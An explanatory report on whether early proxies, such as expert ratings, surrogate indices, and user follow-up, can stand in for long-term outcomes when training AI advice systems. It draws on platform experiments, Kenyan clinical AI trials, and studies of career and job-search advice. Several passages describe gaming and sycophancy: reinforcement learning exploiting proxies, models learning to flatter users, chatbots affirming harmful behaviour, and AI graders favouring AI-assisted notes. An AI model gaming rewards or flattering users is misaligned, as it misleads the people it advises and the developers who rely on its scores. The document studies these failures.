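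In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) later looked at tax records from when more of the children had grown up. Children who moved before age 13 were more likely to go to college, earned more as adults and were less likely to become single parents. The effects were slightly negative for those who moved as adolescents, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives.

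This pattern was hard to see early on because the older children reached the job market first. As an invented example, suppose half the children move at age 5 and eventually earn $3,000 a year more because of it, while the other half move at 15 and earn $1,000 a year less. Ten years after the move, the first group is 15 and the second is 25. Only the second group has adult earnings, so the policy appears to lower earnings by $1,000 a year. After another ten years, both groups have adult earnings, and the average effect is a gain of $1,000 a year.

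A model that got its reward after ten years would have learned to advise these families to stay where they were. A surrogate index based on early earnings wouldn't have helped, because five-year-olds have no earnings. The index would have needed measurements from childhood and older records showing how those measurements relate to adult earnings. Chetty and colleagues conclude that vouchers for families with young children may reduce poverty in the next generation and eventually pay for themselves. This is more useful than advising every family to move or every family to stay.

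### What online platforms have found

Economists have few long trials to learn from, but large online platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, in which they show a change to a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else. Most of these tests last between three days and three months, but the companies care mainly about results over a quarter or a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities concluded at a one-day workshop on this problem. The paper is mainly about ranking algorithms, but it notes that chatbot developers may face the same problem when they adjust a model or its instructions.

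The experts largely agreed that a change rarely looks good early and turns out badly, or the reverse. Microsoft reported that it couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But effects often change size. When Pinterest added badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, though the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

The reversals that do happen are concentrated in a few areas. One is aggressive charging in games, which brings in money now and drives players away later. Another is some kinds of pricing experiment. The best-documented area is the quality of content:

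| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook switched off several quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group | After one month, posts viewed up about 0.4% | After two years, lower overall activity |
| Facebook sent users only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

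Clickbait works on people straight away, but it takes them much longer to decide that a site isn't worth visiting. Microsoft found something similar when it deliberately made Bing's search results worse. Users searched harder at first, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Exciting or flattering advice could plausibly follow the same pattern, and the ratings users give a chatbot on the spot would capture only the immediate effect.

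The claim that reversals are rare comes mostly from the experts' experience, and Sigerson and colleagues admit that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also tend to stop tests of obviously bad changes early, so nobody learns how those tests would have ended. The late outcome in these experiments is usually how much people use the service. Facebook's two-year result shows that clickbait was bad for Facebook, but people who used Facebook less may have been better off.

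### Ninety-five per cent agreement

The most detailed evidence comes from 200 tests at Netflix, which compared 1,098 versions of the service. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of a measure to predict the effect on that measure at day 63. About 95% of the conclusions matched those from the actual day-63 results.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes to a website do very little, and two methods count as agreeing when both find no effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the early prediction identified only 65% of the versions that deserved to launch on the day-63 results. They also report a figure of 79%, which *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on checking early measures, interprets as the share of early launch decisions that the later results supported.

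Suppose the day-63 results would justify launching 100 of every 1,000 versions. At those rates, a company using the early prediction would launch 65 of them, miss 35 and wrongly launch about 17 others. The two methods would disagree on about 52 versions and agree on 95%. But a company that never launched anything would agree with the day-63 results 90% of the time.

So the early results were useful, but not nearly as good as 95% suggests. Developers train on outcomes to find better advice than people already give, so the missed improvements matter more to them than the overall agreement.

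The workshop's experts thought the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself, was often hard to improve on. In Riverside, this naive estimate was off by a factor of nearly two. The two findings are compatible because the experts mostly cared about whether early and late results led to the same decision, and the naive estimate correctly indicated that the programme raised employment. It would be much less reliable for choosing between two programmes if the effects of one faded faster, and a model that gives advice usually has to choose between several options that all do some good.

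### Learning the weights from experiments

Most of the experts preferred to use past experiments rather than ordinary records to learn how early results predict late ones. The main reason is confounding. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of free time, which makes people watch more of a streaming service now and also more likely to keep their subscription.

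Suppose that subscribers with a lot of free time watch ten hours a week and 95% of them renew, while busy subscribers watch four hours and 80% renew. In the records, six extra hours go with 15 extra percentage points of renewal, or 2.5 points per hour. But a new feature that persuaded people to watch for another hour wouldn't give them more free time, so it might raise renewal by only 0.5 points. An index learned from these records would then predict five times the true gain.

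Past experiments avoid this error because random assignment gives both groups about the same amount of free time. If features that added one, two and three hours of viewing raised renewal by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points, the company can work out that each extra hour raises renewal by 0.5 points. It still has to assume that the features affected renewal only through viewing, although Bibaut and colleagues show how to relax that assumption when there are enough other early measures.

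Most experiments are weak because most new features barely change what people do. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) explain in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* that chance reintroduces confounding in such experiments. If a feature has almost no effect, the measured difference in viewing mostly reflects which group happened to get more people with free time, and that group will also renew more. Across thousands of such tests, a simple regression would again give something close to 2.5 points per hour, and adding more tests of the same size wouldn't correct it.

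One remedy is for the company to randomly split the people in each experiment in half, then measure the change in viewing in one half and the change in renewal in the other. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so over many experiments the two changes will be correlated only through the features' real effects.

Netflix has used this kind of approach. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers used past experiments to build a new early measure from several existing ones. The new measure performed better than the old one on 123 past tests. Netflix adopted it and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

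Two organisations at the workshop said that their indices learned from ordinary records agreed well with long-term results on launch decisions. But in a 21-month experiment on the number of adverts at Pandora, a music service, a range of observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

### Why long experiments are scarce

Few organisations can learn the weights from experiments alone, as Netflix did. They would need at least as many long experiments as there are early measures in the index, and many more if the effects are small. Each experiment is expensive to maintain, and if the change being tested is an improvement, the organisation must keep it from some of its users for months.

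The long experiments that exist are unrepresentative. Companies usually stop ordinary tests early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they run deliberate long-term comparisons only for their most important changes. An index learned from these experiments may not work for other changes. The experts warned that an index learned from experiments with notifications could be very misleading for a change to ranking, and that even an index for notifications goes out of date as the company tries new kinds of notification.

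An adviser on jobs or housing would find it much harder than a platform to learn from late results. Netflix can get a late result in nine weeks, while Riverside's took nine years. A platform can also run more experiments in a week than economists can run long trials in a decade. Combining results from many trials would help, but those trials would cover very different programmes and places, as the nine development trials did.

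Another problem is that the surrogate index suits a treatment that happens once, while advice from an AI system tends to continue. If someone keeps asking the same assistant about her career, its later answers will also affect her outcome, and early results can't reflect them. Permanent changes to a platform violate surrogacy for the same reason. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a method for continuing treatments and reports that it outperformed existing methods in two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users.

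Training a model on an index may do the most to make that index inaccurate. One expert at the workshop described companies that find a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then start sending users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60. Those companies knew what they were doing, whereas reinforcement learning could find many such shortcuts without anyone noticing. Developers would need to keep following some people until the late outcome was known, and to check the index against those results each time they trained a new model on it.

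## An AI consultant in Kenyan clinics: expert ratings against patient outcomes

Few kinds of health advice have nine years of records behind them, so developers who want a quick proxy often ask experts to judge the advice or the decision. Researchers in Kenya compared such judgements with patients' outcomes. They randomly gave about half of a group of clinicians an AI system that checked their work. Physicians who read the notes thought the clinicians with AI had made considerably better decisions, but patients' outcomes did not clearly differ between the two groups.

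### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Clinical officers treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which Penda built to catch clinical officers' mistakes.

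A clinical officer types her notes into the electronic record as usual. Whenever she leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends everything she has written so far to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The prompt includes a summary of local guidelines and examples of good and bad notes. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green means no concerns, and yellow shows a bell that she can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge, but she can keep her decision. She never has to ask for advice, whereas Penda's first version worked only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

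NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart, where she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect, and the alert clearly changed his care. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked anaemia in the blood results. After an alert, the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, although the published record shows no further tests. This improved the note, but we can't tell how much it changed the patient's treatment.

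### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI. The researchers asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes from 5,666 of the visits. The physicians, who didn't know the study involved AI, scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table gives the results from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the system.

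| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI | Visits with AI per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% of visits with it. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, only 4.3% of those treated without AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. But if the patients who answered were typical, at least 92% of those whose treatment contained an error felt better within about a week. Most patients' recovery evidently didn't depend on avoiding the errors the physicians counted.

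The physicians also disagreed with one another a good deal. Korom and colleagues had two physicians rate the same notes for 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their disagreement makes individual ratings noisy, but it can't explain why notes written with AI scored better on average.

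### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began a few days later and was designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Because the assignment was random, doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment couldn't distort the comparison as they did in the sepsis records.

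Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was *treatment failure*, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, so the outcome also depended partly on expert judgement. However, the panel judged reported events and didn't know whether the clinical officer had used AI.

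Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The *odds* of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure, and the *odds ratio* here is the AI group's odds divided by the control group's. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, which means slightly higher odds of failure with AI. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, or 23% lower odds with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, so the adjusted result is compatible with no effect.

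### Why the adjustment reversed the result

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088 respectively. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was, as they did for the invented drug that doctors gave mostly to severely ill patients. Here are invented figures for two clinics.

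| Clinic | Control patients | Failures | AI patients | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 3,000 | 72 (2.4%) |
| Healthier patients | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 60 (1.5%) | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) |

The AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the total is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group went to the clinic where failures are common. Random assignment prevents this imbalance only on average. Agweyu and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers rather than thousands of patients, so chance could easily leave the groups unbalanced. Adjusting for the officer also matters, because one officer with many patients and an unusual number of failures can noticeably change a raw total of about 100.

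The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients at the same clinics. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The interval for the raw odds ratio runs from about 0.81 to 1.43, even if we ignore the grouping of patients by officer. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range at 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. They also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker support than it would be if each clinic had been estimated separately.

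### What else the trial measured

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The panel didn't know which notes came from clinicians with AI, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common, or the rating higher, with AI.

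| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis, rated from notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan, rated from notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Incorrect use of malaria drugs | 0.76 | 0.17 to 3.43 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
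| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |

The AI clearly improved the ratings, but it did not clearly improve prescribing or satisfaction. The prescribing measures covered few patients, 315 for antibiotics and 59 for malaria, so they could have missed a real change. The spending figures showed some sign of a change. After adjustment, the average patient in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while the AI cost 4 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues ran the spending analysis after the trial, so it needs confirming.

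### Better notes or better care?

The physicians may have been partly rating the quality of the writing, which could explain the gap between ratings and outcomes. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI and 490 without it. A reader can only give credit for what is in the note, so a clinical officer who listens to a baby's heart but doesn't record it gets the same rating as one who never listened. In the trial, the ratings for diagnosis, treatment and completeness all rose by nearly the same amount, as we'd expect if fuller notes gave the panel a better impression of everything. But taking a better history could also have improved the diagnosis and treatment.

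*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers saw each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patient separately and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The feedback led the health workers to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

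After the model's feedback, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that were also negative. They didn't detect significantly more cases. The model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's decisions as towards them.

This is good evidence that people who read notes can overestimate an improvement in care. It doesn't show that Penda's patients got no benefit, because the Nigerian health workers had different training and used a different system. The physicians treated all the patients themselves for ethical reasons, so Abaluck and colleagues couldn't compare outcomes. An on-site physician's opinion is still a proxy for those outcomes, though a better informed one.

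### How many patients a small benefit needs

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which by this formula takes about 2,300 patients per group. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, it is

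7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002² ≈ 73,000

per group. The real number would be higher, because patients of the same clinical officer tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this in their plan by multiplying by 1.5, which would bring the total to about 110,000 per group.

Even if the AI lowers the odds of failure by 23%, a trial of this size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the trial would have needed about 40,000 patients, roughly four times as many as it had. Its results therefore make it unlikely that the AI halves failures, but they provide little evidence about smaller benefits. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

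A small benefit could still be worth having. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so lowering the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points would prevent about 800 failures a year. At 4 cents a visit, the model would cost $16,000 a year, or $20 for each failure prevented, not counting supporting software and staff.

### What happens after fourteen days

A third explanation is that some benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. If Njeri had diagnosed a cold and sent the baby home, he might well have seemed fine on day 14, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success. Most patients, though, had infections, many of which clear up by themselves. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, points out in the Birmingham centre's article that even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may make little difference to such patients.

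The trial gives little reason to expect later benefits in high blood pressure or diabetes, the most obvious places to look for them. Clinicians with AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without AI. Of those patients, 17% started treatment in the AI group and 24% in the control group. Both differences could be due to chance. Clinicians with AI also classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes, although Agweyu and colleagues suggest that some weren't counted as at risk because the AI had already identified them as having the disease. Longer follow-up might still find a benefit, but probably only in rarer problems such as the baby's heart defect.

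All three explanations could be partly right. The best guess is that AI Consult helps patients a little and that the ratings overstate how much. The Nigerian results give reason to doubt that the ratings are accurate, and the adjusted outcome estimate points towards a benefit but does not establish one.

### If the ratings were the reward

Much of the appeal of expert ratings as a training signal is that they require fewer visits than patient outcomes do. By the same formula, detecting the fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49% takes about 750 visits per group, around a hundredth of the number needed to detect the small fall in treatment failures. A developer could collect that many ratings in weeks. Patient satisfaction is even easier to collect, but a reward based on it would have been no higher with AI Consult than without it.

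Training on the ratings could reward whatever raises them most easily. If longer notes raise them, a model can learn to produce longer notes without giving better advice. Developers could estimate this effect by adding detail to notes by clinicians who worked without AI, keeping every decision the same, and having physicians rate both versions. Any difference in the treatment ratings would then come from the added detail.

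A *rubric* makes ratings more specific by listing what a good answer should contain, with points for each item. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, uses rubrics written by physicians. In an invented example, a rubric for a baby with a fever gives 5 points for checking the heart rate and 3 for telling the parents when to come back, and takes off 5 for prescribing an antibiotic without any sign of a bacterial infection. An answer with both good items and no antibiotic would score 8 out of 8. Raters can agree more easily on whether an answer mentions the heart rate than on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4, and another language model can do the checking.

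A model used as the grader may also rate AI-assisted care too favourably. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same rating form as the physicians. The models' ratings agreed with the physicians' slightly better than the physicians' ratings agreed with one another. But the models' ratings implied that AI Consult had cut treatment errors by 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% from the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, is a possible reason. A language model had already checked the notes during the visit, and clinicians had often changed them in response, so another model from the same company might have rated them too favourably. Reinforcement learning would put much stronger pressure on the grader, because it would adjust the model giving the advice towards any wording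 that scored well.

The choice of rubric items matters as much as the choice of grader. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the AI. The AI's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, but in 7.8% it included a recommendation that the physicians considered actively harmful. More than half of those recommendations ended up in the clinician's final notes. Nearly every visit would have received full marks on a rubric that checked only agreement with guidelines, so training on it would have done almost nothing to reduce the harmful advice.

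### Grading the decision instead of the result

Despite these problems, there is a good case for rewarding sound decisions rather than good results. In the trial, about 98% of patients had no treatment failure, so a reward based on that outcome would give nearly every consultation the full reward, including most of those with errors. It would reward a clinician who missed the baby's heart defect and penalise one who did everything right for a patient who got worse anyway. Physicians can grade the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment separately, which makes credit assignment much easier because the grades show which part was wrong.

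Training on some outcomes can also reward bad advice. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of patients who got only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they wanted. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a model rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere could learn to recommend unnecessary drugs, which a physician grading the prescription would mark down.

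That works only if the physician knows the drug is unnecessary. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult may have failed to change antibiotic prescribing because giving antibiotics for a fever is an ingrained habit. Raters with the same habit would approve of the prescription, much as paediatricians in 2000 would have approved of delaying peanuts. More raters would help with the disagreements that Korom and colleagues measured, but not with a mistake that most physicians make. A rubric would contain the same mistake if its writers shared it.

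Developers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to rubric items that randomised trials support than to those based only on expert agreement. In the infant peanut case, a trial of 640 children was enough to show that an item was wrong, because the difference in allergy rates was so large. In ordinary primary care, testing one item with a small effect on a rare outcome could take the 73,000 patients per group calculated above, so many items would still have to be based on expert opinion.

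## Career and personal advice: what follow-up can show

Penda's patients could say within two weeks whether they felt better. Someone who asks a language model whether to leave teaching for engineering may not know for years whether the move was good. If she switches, longer follow-up can show more about her engineering career, including what she earns, but not how she would have done if she had kept teaching.

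### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, ran in July 2025. The 2,302 participants, all UK adults, each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight of the nine conditions, the model gave advice on that topic. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it was told to suggest concrete steps, and whether it could see the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, participants chatted with the model about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

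In the advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. The rate was 64.8% for conversations about careers and 73.0% for those about health. Both figures come from a separate analysis by topic, which is presumably why they are below the overall rate. Some career advice probably takes more than three weeks to act on. High stakes didn't deter people much, since more than 60% said they had followed advice that a language model classed as high-stakes.

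Following the advice didn't make people noticeably happier than chatting about a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group, on a type of scale that usually has a standard deviation of about 1. The hobby chat may have caused part of that gap by cheering people up. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, and the margin of error included zero. Everyone in the trial had a conversation, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

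### Three weeks into a career

A follow-up after three weeks can show whether someone has rewritten her CV, applied for a course or asked for a pay rise. It can also detect early distress, and the trial found no sign that the advice increased depression or anxiety. But an employee who resigned on the day of the conversation might still be working out her notice. The trial didn't measure pay or job changes, so it provides no evidence on whether the career advice was good.

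Even the 75.6% is uncertain, because people may misremember what they did or say what they think researchers want to hear. Job applications and payslips would be a better check, but they would leave out most advice about relationships.

The answers would also make a poor training signal. People who said they had followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more on the well-being scale at follow-up than those who hadn't. This isn't good evidence that the advice worked, because in the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The trial assigned conversations at random, but people chose whether to act on them, so comparing those who did with those who didn't is confounded. A model rewarded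 whenever a user followed its advice and felt better would get much of its reward from people who were going to improve anyway.

The model might also learn to flatter. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the model had flattered them more in the conversation. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which users preferred agreeable chatbots for advice on personal conflicts, although those chatbots often affirmed harmful or illegal behaviour and left users more convinced that they themselves were right. Expert ratings have a different problem, which is low agreement between raters. When the institute asked clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to grade how harmful pieces of advice were, their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, compared with 0.22 among the physicians who looked for treatment errors in Penda's notes.

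### Why engineers earn more than teachers

For careers, governments hold a much better outcome measure than a questionnaire, because tax records show what people earn for decades. The obvious way to use them is to compare the average earnings of people who chose different fields. But engineers may earn more than teachers because engineering pays better, or because the people who become engineers would earn more in any job. The difference in average earnings is the sum of two parts:

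engineers' average − teachers' average = payoff + selection bias

The payoff is how much more engineers earn than they would have earned as teachers. The selection bias is the difference between what they would have earned as teachers and what actual teachers earn.

Suppose engineers average $70,000 and teachers $50,000, but the engineers would have averaged $62,000 as teachers. Engineering raises their average salary by $8,000, and the other $12,000 of the gap is selection bias. A model trained on salaries would attribute the full $20,000 gap to engineering.

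### Either side of an admission cut-off

University admissions in Norway assign some students' fields almost at random. *Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection* (Kirkebøen, Leuven and Mogstad, 2014) examines about 50,000 people who first applied between 1998 and 2004, and their earnings eight years after they applied. Applicants rank up to 15 courses and receive scores that depend mostly on their school grades. Starting with the highest-scoring applicants, a central office offers each person the course they ranked highest among those with places left. A popular course therefore has a cut-off, the lowest score that gets a place. Applicants can't know it in advance, because it depends on who else applies and how many places the government funds that year.

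Suppose the cut-off for teaching is 48, and two applicants both rank teaching first and humanities second. One scores 49 and gets into teaching, while the other scores 47 and gets into humanities. They had the same preferences and nearly the same grades, so the difference in their later earnings is mostly due to the field they studied. With enough such pairs, the comparison works much like a randomised trial.

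Some admitted applicants drop out, and some rejected ones reapply the next year and get in, so crossing the cut-off raised the share who completed their preferred field only from about 46% to 62%. To allow for this, economists divide the jump in average earnings by the jump in completion. If people just above the cut-off earned $1,600 a year more than people just below it (an invented figure), the payoff for those whose field changed would be 1,600 / 0.16 = $10,000 a year. This assumes that getting the place affects earnings only through the field a person completes, and not by, say, boosting their confidence.

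### Compared with what?

A field's effect on earnings depended heavily on the applicant's *next-best option*, the field she would have entered if she hadn't got her preferred one. The table gives Kirkebøen and colleagues' estimates of how much completing teaching or science changed annual earnings, for each of four next-best options.

| Next-best option | Teaching | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | +$22,250 | +$53,710 |
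| Social science | +$31,370 | +$69,590 |
| Business | −$21,080 | −$4,920 |
| Engineering | −$33,940 | −$2,210 |

The two small losses for science could easily be due to chance, but the other six estimates are statistically significant. If would-be teachers were split equally among these four next-best options, teaching would lose them an average of $350 a year. Rewarding a model with that average would barely push it toward or away from recommending teaching, whoever was asking, although the choice could gain or lose a person tens of thousands of dollars a year.

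In the Norwegian sample, the most common next-best options for teaching applicants were humanities and social science, so the average payoff to teaching was positive. Rewarding a model with the real average would have made it more likely to recommend teaching even to people who would otherwise have become engineers. Across all pairs of fields, the completed field accounted for 45% of the variation in estimated payoffs. Adding the next-best option raised this to 96%.

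The person's own preference matters too. Completing science raised earnings by $38,580 among applicants who ranked it above teaching, and completing teaching raised earnings by $23,460 among those who ranked it above science. Both groups earned more in the field they preferred, probably because they knew something about their own abilities. A model that told everyone to choose the field with the higher average pay would therefore have given many of them bad advice.

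A chatbot could at least ask users what they would do otherwise, and many users mention it anyway. Developers would then need to estimate a separate payoff for each pair of fields, which takes a lot of data. Only 1,251 people in the sample had law as their next-best option, and their estimated payoff from teaching has a standard error of about $128,000. The estimates also apply only to people whose field depended on whether they were just above or below a cut-off. A student with top grades, who could enter any course, might gain more or less.

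### Advice that works until everyone gets it

The results of job-search advice arrive sooner, and researchers can assign the advice at random. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, tested it on all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark on 17 March 2019. Recipients had to log in to a government website every week. One group saw suggestions for other occupations, another saw the number of vacancies in the occupations they had already chosen, and a third saw both. The control group saw only general information about the website.

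For each occupation, the researchers counted which jobs unemployed people had moved into between 2013 and 2016, and the website suggested the most common ones. The counts didn't show whether those moves had helped the people who made them, so the trial was a useful check on the advice.

Altmann and colleagues also varied the share of job seekers who got advice in each area. They advised none in 10 of Denmark's 98 municipalities, 60% in 44 and 90% in the other 44. Because people look for work in neighbouring towns, the researchers calculated the share advised in each municipality and those bordering it. The table compares people who got occupation suggestions with the control group in similar areas over the following 12 months.

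| Share of local job seekers advised | Found a job (points) | Hours worked | Earnings (kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +3.4 | +76 | +12,746 |
| 50% to 75% | +0.5 | +3 | +1,213 |
| Over 75% | −0.8 | −13 | −2,014 |

The suggestions raised earnings by 8.7% in areas where few people got advice, but the gain disappeared where most people did. The 8.7% may be too high, since its margin of error runs from about 3% to 14% and the suggestions changed behaviour only slightly. Nationally, the share of applications that went to suggested occupations rose from 26.5% to about 27.1%. Still, the other two kinds of advice showed the same pattern, and the application data help explain it. In areas where few people got advice, those who did applied for jobs with less competition. As more people got it, they increasingly competed with one another.

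Suppose a town has ten vacancies for care workers that few people know about. If a website tells ten job seekers about them, all ten may find work. If it tells a hundred, there are still only ten jobs, so ninety people will have wasted an application. A developer who tested the advice on only ten people would conclude that it always works.

Advice can also help its recipients get jobs at the expense of people who never received it. Suppose 50 advised and 50 unadvised people compete for 20 jobs and, because of the advice, 15 jobs go to the first group and 5 to the second. The advised group does three times as well, which would look like a success in an ordinary randomised trial, but no more people are in work than before. Altmann and colleagues found no sign of such harm in Denmark, where unadvised people seemed, if anything, to benefit when others applied elsewhere.

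So the pair of outcomes used for the peanut trial, Y(1) with the advice and Y(0) without it, isn't enough for a labour market. Each outcome also depends on *s*, the share of other people who get advice. Altmann and colleagues' straight-line estimates imply these gains in annual earnings for the occupation suggestions, in kroner, compared with a place where nobody gets advice:

gain if advised = 18,412 − 18,283s

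gain if not advised = 7,915s

If every job seeker gets advice, each gains only 129 kroner. If we treat all advice as equally effective, the average gain across everyone is s(18,412 − 18,283s) + (1 − s)(7,915s), where s is the share of job seekers who get advice. The average peaks at about 6,600 kroner, or 4.5% of average earnings, when half of them do. This estimate is rough because the gain for unadvised people could be due to chance. But it suggests that a language model used by most job seekers in a town should not give them all the same suggestion, even if it would help any one of them.

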